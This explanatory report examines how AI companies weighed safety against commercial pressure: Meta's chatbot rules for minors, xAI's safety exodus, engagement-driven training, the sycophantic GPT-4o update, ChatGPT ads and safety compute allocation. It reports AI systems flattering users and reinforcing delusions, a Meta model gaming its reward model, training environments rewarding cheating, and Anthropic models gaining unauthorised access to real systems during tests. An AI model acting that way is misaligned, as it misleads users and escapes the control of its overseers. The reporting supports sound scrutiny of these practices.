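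People outside the companies also disagree about what age checks should require of users, who may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan to prove their age. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told the Associated Press that age verification can protect privacy "but it is not easy" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

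OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Investors thought the feature offered too little reward for its risk. The company was turning towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests", and it shut its video app Sora the same month. Some employees questioned whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission. The objectors got the result they wanted, but no published account establishes whether OpenAI would still have stopped if it had expected the feature to make a lot of money.

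### Meta's rules for minors

Meta's written standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta removed these passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

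Reuters found several examples of this kind in the document, which several departments had approved. Reviewers can miss a bad line in more than 200 pages, but the number of examples makes a simple oversight less likely.

Meta's standards were also permissive on other sensitive subjects. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people over characteristics such as race, so the chatbot could write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters flagged. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, pointed out that producing such material is different from letting a user post it. Social media companies' rules for user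 posts may therefore be a poor starting point for chatbots.

Internal messages from early 2024 show more clearly who decided the rules for minors. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a child safety lawsuit and made public in January 2026. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic AI characters under 18 for adults to talk to was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

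The state says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overruled the safety staff. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to stress "choice and non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March, two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls. One wrote that staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

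Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even its selection showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. One of the messages does attribute those views to him. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports both that he opposed explicit conversations with minors and that he rejected the controls.

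These accounts are compatible, because an executive can forbid explicit conversations with younger teenagers and still allow romantic ones. The written standards that Reuters later reviewed allowed romantic conversations. But none of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg. They record what colleagues understood him to want, and an employee in a dispute has a reason to claim the chief executive's support. The evidence that safety staff objected is stronger, because Sinha's and Clegg's objections are in their own words.

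Meta then came under pressure from outside the company. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta again in September 2025, urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. In August a New Mexico judge fined Meta $567 million and ordered restrictions on the chatbots as part of a wider ruling on Facebook and Instagram. Huamani and Schuettler note that the order covers only children in that state and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

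Later that month, Meta settled a separate child-safety case with 47 state attorneys general, agreeing to change its products and pay up to about $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers objected to the concessions because they might have violated the US Constitution if a law or court had imposed them. Child-safety advocates welcomed the settlement's stronger age checks and time limits.

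### xAI and the argument against a safety team

Musk rejects the idea that a company needs a separate safety team. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving, and that half of the company's 12 founders had now gone. Former employees then complained to The Verge about the company's approach to safety.

Some xAI staff were unhappy about Grok's focus on sexual content, and Musk reportedly pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one source said in The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, and Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". By then, users had made more than a million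 sexualised images with Grok, including deepfakes of real women and minors, according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*.

Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to make the company work faster. He replied to the complaint about safety that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed safety teams as a "fake department" for calming outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either.

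He has a point, because a separate safety team can let everyone else treat preventing harm as someone else's job. If the engineers who build an image generator also have to prevent its abuse, they can design it differently from the start. But a car company's engineers work under government safety standards and outside crash tests, so someone checks their cars even if the company has no department with "safety" in its name. At the time, few comparable tests existed for image generators. And an engineer whose manager wants a feature this week may find it hard to object without a colleague whose job is to back the objection.

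The former employees were probably exaggerating when they said there was no safety work. In his farewell post, Norman Mu, who had led a safety team at xAI, listed the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. But he and the head of product safety were both leaving, so his list is better evidence of the safety work xAI had done than of what remained.

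At least one employee, the engineer Devin Kim, says he objected months before the wave of departures. He claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety in developing Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If emails or meeting invitations support his allegations, xAI will find it harder to argue that nobody foresaw the problems.

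### Predictions and measurements

The objectors' warning about age checks has the best support. OpenAI's age check had an error rate of about 12%, which would have left an adults-only feature open to many minors. But the feature never launched, so nobody knows how many minors would have used it or how it would have affected them.

The prediction that erotic chats would cause unhealthy attachment remains untested for the same reason. Families and eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including suicides, and the states argue that its agreeable, engaging design reinforces delusions. The lawsuits make the worry about attachment more plausible, but their claims are unproven and concern the ordinary chatbot, so they don't establish how much erotica would add to the risk. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on that question. Such research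 would need to compare similar users with and without access, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out erotic chats.

Grok provides the clearest evidence of harm after a company released a product with loose limits. The figure of a million images is a count of what users made, and the deepfakes harmed the women they depicted regardless of whether users enjoyed making them. This supports the fear that loose rules and weak safeguards will produce large amounts of abusive material. It is much weaker evidence about text-only erotica between a chatbot and a consenting adult, which involves no image of a real person.

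Clegg was right about the backlash at Meta. Checking his other worry, that sexual conversations would dominate teenagers' use of the companions, would require usage figures. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages, which shows that the safeguards failed but not how often teenagers had such conversations. The New Mexico verdicts don't show this either, because they dealt with Facebook and Instagram more broadly.

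Advocates of looser rules made predictions that are just as hard to check. OpenAI has not shown how many adults wanted erotica from ChatGPT, how many would have paid for it, or whether they would have been better off. A limited trial with adults who had already proved their age could answer some of this without relying on the error-prone age check. User ratings alone wouldn't show whether people were better off, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update demonstrated.

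## Engagement measures against users' wellbeing

Engagement metrics measure how much people use a product, for example by how often they return or how long they stay. A company can easily count how many people return to its chatbot each day, but it is much harder to tell whether they are better off for using it. Product teams rely on engagement metrics because people tend to return to useful products, and because returning users are the ones who pay or see advertisements. Safety staff worry that people also return because they are lonely or because the chatbot flatters them.

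### From a thumbs-up to a new model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team defined its goal as increasing engagement and went through 15 versions of the model to pursue it.

Meta started by recording whether users replied within ten minutes, gave an answer a heart or a thumbs-up, or sent written feedback. It also asked trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two possible answers.

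Engineers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts these preferences by scoring each answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Next, the chatbot writes several answers to the same message. Engineers train the chatbot on the answer with the highest score, then use reinforcement learning to push it further toward high-scoring answers. At Meta, the annotators' choices supplied most of the reward because users' reactions were noisy. But the engineers also selected training examples using predictions of whether users would reply or give a thumbs-up.

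An A/B test then compares two versions of the product on randomly chosen groups of users. Meta typically gave the new version to 10% of its traffic for a week and kept another 10% on the old one. It judged success mainly by "breadth", which is how regularly the average user chats, and "depth", which is how much people chat if they chat at all. The best gain in breadth was 8.8%. If the average user had chatted on a hypothetical two days a week, that would mean one extra day of use a week for roughly every six users.

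Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The exception was version 12. The reward model rated it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that didn't appeal to users, partly by using far more emojis. Meta's engineers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They noticed the fault because people chatted less. If the chatbot had instead learned something that users enjoyed but that harmed them, it would have passed the same test.

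Safety staff can argue over the weight of each reward signal and remove unsafe conversations from the training data. Meta releases only versions that pass automated safety tests and a review by testers who try to provoke harmful answers. Safety staff can also object to the version that wins an A/B test, but by then the product team has a measured gain to defend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

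OpenAI's engineers made many versions of this update with slightly different training recipes. They picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

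Besides the new reward signal from users' ratings, HH had fresher data and made better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings shaped the answers during training, while users' daily returns to the chatbot helped persuade OpenAI to choose HH over the other candidates. Engagement would therefore still have influenced that choice if OpenAI had removed the ratings from the reward.

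HH also did well in the formal tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The testers who had doubts about HH belonged to OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

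OpenAI's account is that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery on Slack but reported only a problem with tone. It matters which is right, because overlooking vague unease is more forgivable than launching after being told correctly what was wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It then rolled the model back to the March version, which was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have meant losing gains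 in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That description fits a thumbs-up, which a user gives seconds after reading an answer, better than it fits a measure of whether users return each day, since people can keep coming back to a flattering chatbot for months.

### Why the testers lost

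An A/B test is very good at detecting small average gains. If 50% of users return the next day with the old version and 51% with the new one, and each group contains 100,000 people, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.22 percentage points, so the one-point gain is almost certainly real. A product manager can also point out that one percent of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had later in 2025 is 8 million people, while a tester who says that the model feels off can't offer a comparable number.

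The same test can easily miss a rare harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of them would presumably have been ill without a chatbot. If a new version raised the figure by a fifth, to 0.084%, a test with 100,000 users in each group would find about 70 such people in one and 84 in the other. Chance typically shifts that difference by about 12, so the test could not distinguish the increase from noise. Across 800 million users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people showing these signs.

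Larger groups, of about 620,000 people each, would give OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and it has more than enough users for that. But OpenAI would also have to count the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

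The testers also faced a newer practice of judging ChatGPT by how much people used it. Nick Turley, who runs the product, said that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, whether users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

The worry about dependence predates ChatGPT. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, considered the arrangement risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

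The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises the chatbot caused, because some people in any group of several hundred million will have one. But the averages in the user trials could not have picked up individual cases like these.

### What OpenAI changed

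Besides promising to let behaviour problems block a launch, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. It said it would accept testers' impressions as grounds for a block even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Under these rules, the Model Behavior team could in principle have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not specify how strong the testers' doubts must be or whose doubts count, so executives still have to weigh those doubts against the A/B results.

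GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University worked with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, to compare the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman announced the friendlier settings and adult mode the same month.

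OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show that, but HH also brought people back, so they aren't enough to prove that engagement is healthy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes a more demanding standard from the company, that people should use ChatGPT when it helps and "not use it when it isn't". The product team would have to accept some lost visits as a good result to apply that standard.

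### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising changes how much a company earns from extra conversations. A subscriber who chats twice as much pays the same fee and costs more to serve, but a free user who chats more can see more advertisements.

OpenAI published its advertising principles before it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertisements would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalisation. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company did not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18 or near topics such as mental health. During the trial, it chose advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and, unless users opted out, their past chats, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

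OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig resigned the same day. She had been a researcher at the company for two years and had helped shape its models, their pricing and its safety policies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes her essay explaining why she left. Hitzig accepted that models are expensive and that advertising can pay for them. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, in part because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she feared that advertising revenue would lead to this information being used to manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override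 its own rules".

Hitzig proposed using profits from some customers to pay for others, giving outsiders real power to oversee how the company uses people's data, or putting the data under a trust with a legal duty to users. Altman defends advertising on the grounds that it gives people who can't afford a subscription access to better models. Hitzig wants to keep that access too, so they disagree mainly about whether a company can be trusted to police its own source of revenue.

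ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By October 2026, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* puts annualised revenue at $1 billion, less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had predicted $2.4 billion for the year, so its advertising staff have reason to seek more revenue.

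AdExchanger also reports that early advertisements sat in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, while the latest format has no box and has its label off to the side. An OpenAI spokesperson said that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad" and that advertisements remain distinct from answers. The change gives Hitzig's prediction some support, but it isn't evidence that advertisers influence the answers. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the advertisements. Few dismissals could mean that people like the advertisements or that they don't notice them.

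The promise about time spent also doesn't rule out a goal like Code Orange's, since a company can seek more daily users without making their conversations longer.

Hitzig compared OpenAI with the young Facebook, which told users they would control their data and vote on its policies. Fidji Simo, who signed OpenAI's advertising principles, had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday. Facebook's ranking of posts is a closer precedent for the HH dispute. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, and presented this as better for people's wellbeing even if they spent less time on the site. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from documents leaked by former product manager Frances Haugen, that Facebook's own researchers had later warned that the change rewarded outrage. Facebook said the coverage used its research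 selectively. The precedent is inexact because Facebook mostly ranked what other people had written, while an AI company can train its chatbot to write whatever keeps a user interested.

### Do engagement and wellbeing conflict?

The best experimental evidence that they can comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic AI or one that told them they were in the wrong. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average ratings differed from the other group's.

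| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People therefore preferred the AI that made them less willing to apologise, the pattern the Model Behavior team feared. But in the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Some of its users had presumably behaved well, and it isn't clear that they should have been more willing to apologise. The experiment also can't show how people would respond to a chatbot that agreed when it should and disagreed tactfully. Participants reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. The version published in Science, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and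 promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people.

Longer studies have had more mixed results. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that the humanlike voice that had prompted the study made no difference. Heavy use may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

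*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also followed users over time, and found that sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. More intensive use at the start predicted about twice the odds of still using chatbots at the follow-up, but using them for companionship made no detectable difference to those odds. A company that selects chatbot versions for continued use therefore wouldn't necessarily be selecting for companionship. But intensive use also predicted somewhat more companionship use later, so pushing people to chat more could still increase it.

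*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) measured the everyday psychological functioning of people using Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, when they started and again in the fourth week. More active days, sessions and minutes were each linked to better functioning in the fourth week, even after the researchers adjusted for functioning at the start. The number of messages sent was not linked to functioning. The links were weak, with each measure of use explaining between 0.58% and 2.15% of the remaining variation, and people who feel better may be more inclined to keep using the chatbot.

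Recruitment can distort such comparisons too. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 adults who had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for more than a month. The sample leaves out anyone who quit within a month, whether because the service upset them or because they no longer needed it.

Engagement and wellbeing don't always conflict. A person may return to a chatbot because it helped yesterday or because they have stopped calling their friends, and both visits count equally toward the number of daily users. Engineers can't correct for this by choosing a better measure of use, because telling the two cases apart requires knowing what happens to the person away from the chatbot.

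Companies could test this better than academics can, because they already assign users to different versions at random. They could ask a sample of users from each group about their sleep, mood and contact with friends. About 6,300 respondents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a very small average difference (0.05 standard deviations). Running the test for long enough would be harder. If the effects take a month to appear, the test would have to run about four times as long as Meta's, and the product team would have to hold back a version that users already prefer.

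## How compute and staff are divided

Month-long trials and tests for emotional reliance need chips and staff that other teams in the company also want. The same chips can be used to train the next model, serve customers or run safety experiments, and buying more hasn't ended the competition for them. "There's not going to be enough compute," OpenAI president Greg Brockman told the newsletter writer taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. In a video that OpenAI posted on X, he said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Safety researchers therefore compete for chips with both the products and capabilities researchers, who can themselves lose chips to the products.

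### Quarterly budgets and "flex" requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, gives the fullest public description of how a lab divides its chips. OpenAI gave its teams a regular compute budget, reassessed every quarter. Researchers whose projects came up between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, which is capacity beyond the budget. Executives decided on these requests, and Mira Murati was among those involved. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told one safety team when its requests were refused.

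A quarterly budget suits teams that know what they will need. Engineers planning a large training run can say months ahead how many chips it will take and which launch depends on it. A researcher exploring an open question often can't, because the result of January's experiment determines what to try in February. Flex compute is meant for such cases. If executives refuse a request for it, the researcher may have to wait for the next budget, and by then other teams will have new projects.

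Executives can also leave a safety team short of resources without deciding to, by refusing its requests one at a time. They may have a good reason for each refusal, such as a launch next week or a training run that has fallen behind. The team may get almost nothing over a year, but no one will notice unless someone adds up the refusals. A promise of a fixed share should prevent this, and OpenAI made one in 2023.

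### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

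The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then solve the harder problems by running it on vast amounts of compute. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The announcement helped OpenAI before the team had run any experiments. In a 2026 investigation, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Leike told the magazine, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." Researchers who worry about superintelligence have a reason to stay at a company that offers them a fifth of its chips. Leike's remark doesn't establish that OpenAI never meant to deliver the compute, since a sincere promise can also keep staff.

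Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

Counting chips understates the shortfall when a team's chips are old. For example, if a team has 2% of a company's chips and each does a third of the work of an average chip, the team has about 0.7% of the computing power (these figures are invented). The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

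Leike complained to Murati. According to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, an executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not think the company could keep its public promise, and better arguments for individual experiments would probably not have changed much. Murati and McGrew did not respond to Kahn's questions in 2024, and OpenAI did not comment.

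As a co-founder and board member, Sutskever might have been able to appeal over their heads, but he lost his influence in November 2023. He voted to fire Altman, publicly regretted it, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win an argument over its compute. Five of them said that the shortage got worse after that month, but another said that the team had faced it from the start. If that person is right, Sutskever couldn't get the chips that the company had promised him even while he was on the board.

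The team still published some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Leike resigned, complaining that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

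Leike made his complaint under his own name, and two news organisations heard similar accounts two years apart. But some of the same people may have spoken to both, and the figure of 1% to 2% is the sources' estimate. OpenAI could correct it by publishing its allocation records for those ten months.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. These options differ more than they seem to because an AI company's stock of chips grows so fast.

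Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing a year at the time of the pledge, and this capacity multiplies by 2.5 each year (both figures are invented). Capacity would be 100 units in the first year, 250 in the second, 625 in the third and about 1,563 in the fourth. "Compute we've secured to date" is the original 100 units, so 20% of it is 20 units. The table shows what share of each year's capacity would go to alignment.

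| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 80 |
| A fifth of all capacity every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 508 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge to dedicate 20% of its compute implies about 25 times as much compute as the least generous. The pledge's phrase "secured to date" rules out the most generous reading, but people could easily miss that. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips that the company had yet to buy. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it might cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the 20% a share of a larger total.

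Growth of 2.5 times a year is probably on the low side. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capacity may well grow even faster than spending, because newer chips generally do more work per dollar. If capacity tripled every year, 20 units spread evenly would be less than 0.2% of the fourth year's capacity.

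The reported 1% to 2% is less than either of the first two readings would require. The team existed only during the first year, when an even spread would have given it 5%. That figure is slightly unfair to OpenAI because new chips arrive throughout the year. If capacity rose smoothly from 100 units to 250, it would average about 164 over the year, and five units would be about 3% of that, which is still more than the team reportedly received.

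Only a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end fits. Suppose that the team used 1.5 units in the first year and alignment researchers got nothing in the next two. OpenAI could then supply the remaining 18.5 units in the fourth year with about 1.2% of its capacity, and it would have kept the pledge as worded. The four-year deadline, July 2027, has not yet passed.

The team asked for more compute early on and did not get it. There is a technical argument for waiting, since the team planned to use vast amounts of compute only after it had built its automated researcher. But waiting also makes the promised compute less useful, because the models that researchers need to study get bigger every year. Twenty units of compute that would have been enough for many experiments on a 2023 model might be enough for only a few on a 2027 model.

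### One team or the whole company

OpenAI also has the narrower defence that it never promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. The wording of the pledge supports this, since the company dedicated the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected "many teams to contribute". Work by other teams on the same problem would therefore count towards the pledge.

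In 2024 OpenAI told a group of US senators that it was still honouring its compute pledge, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company. That is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. When OpenAI announced the pledge in 2023, it distinguished the two, saying that the new team's work came in addition to existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to limit problems such as misuse, bias and overreliance. If compute for those efforts counts, the company could have met much of its pledge with work it was already doing.

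Even on the original wording, if the compute was spread evenly, other teams would have had to use 3% to 4% of the company's compute on superintelligence alignment in the first year to make up the difference. That is at least one and a half times what the dedicated team reportedly had. This is possible, but it would be odd for a company to give most of its alignment compute to people outside the team it had set up for the purpose. It also fits poorly with Murati's reported answer. According to the New Yorker, she told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, when she could have told him that other teams were using the compute.

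To avoid this kind of dispute, a company could promise named teams a specific number of chip-hours each year, on hardware as new as the capabilities team uses. Executives would then have less room to reinterpret the promise when chips run short, which may be why they rarely make one this specific.

### Moving engineers to security

Executives can reassign staff faster than they can hire them. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams paused development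 of most new features.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily taken teams off their previous work. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests, but it had moved the teams months before that revelation. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it acted because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because its staff were using far more autonomous agents than before.

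OpenAI reportedly made a similar move in August 2026, when Sottiaux put a quarter of its production engineers on security work. Both cases differ sharply from how the Superalignment team was treated, and I suspect the main reason is who benefits from the work.

The theft of an AI company's models or customer data would quickly hurt the company, so product managers have their own reasons to want good security. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, was preparing for systems that did not yet exist, and the harm it feared would fall mostly on outsiders.

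Anthropic says the move also left out evaluations, especially those that outside organisations run, and the incidents it later disclosed happened in that kind of test. The company had assigned its extra engineers to areas where it expected attacks, but a misconfigured test environment had left its models connected to the internet.

Anthropic also had too few people to check its training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in what engineers call environments, and some environments accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to examine each one that the automated checks flagged. It froze changes to its environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the review process and fixed the faults. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. More chips would have made this problem worse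 by letting the company train on more unvetted environments.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic began reporting how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this division as one of three measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

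News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and development. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The 6% figure is safer to use because it appears in both accounts.

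Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with the Superalignment team's 1% to 2%. The 6% covers safety work across Anthropic as a share of its research compute, while the 1% to 2% is one team's share of all OpenAI's compute, including the chips that serve customers. If research took 60% of Anthropic's chips (an invented figure), 6% of research compute would be 3.6% of the total. The two figures are also more than two years apart.

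A share measured over a single week can also mislead. If safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share falls to 4% even though its compute hasn't been cut. A quarterly average, reported with the absolute amount, would be more informative. With compute spending growing fourfold each year, a constant share could mean a rapidly growing number of experiments.

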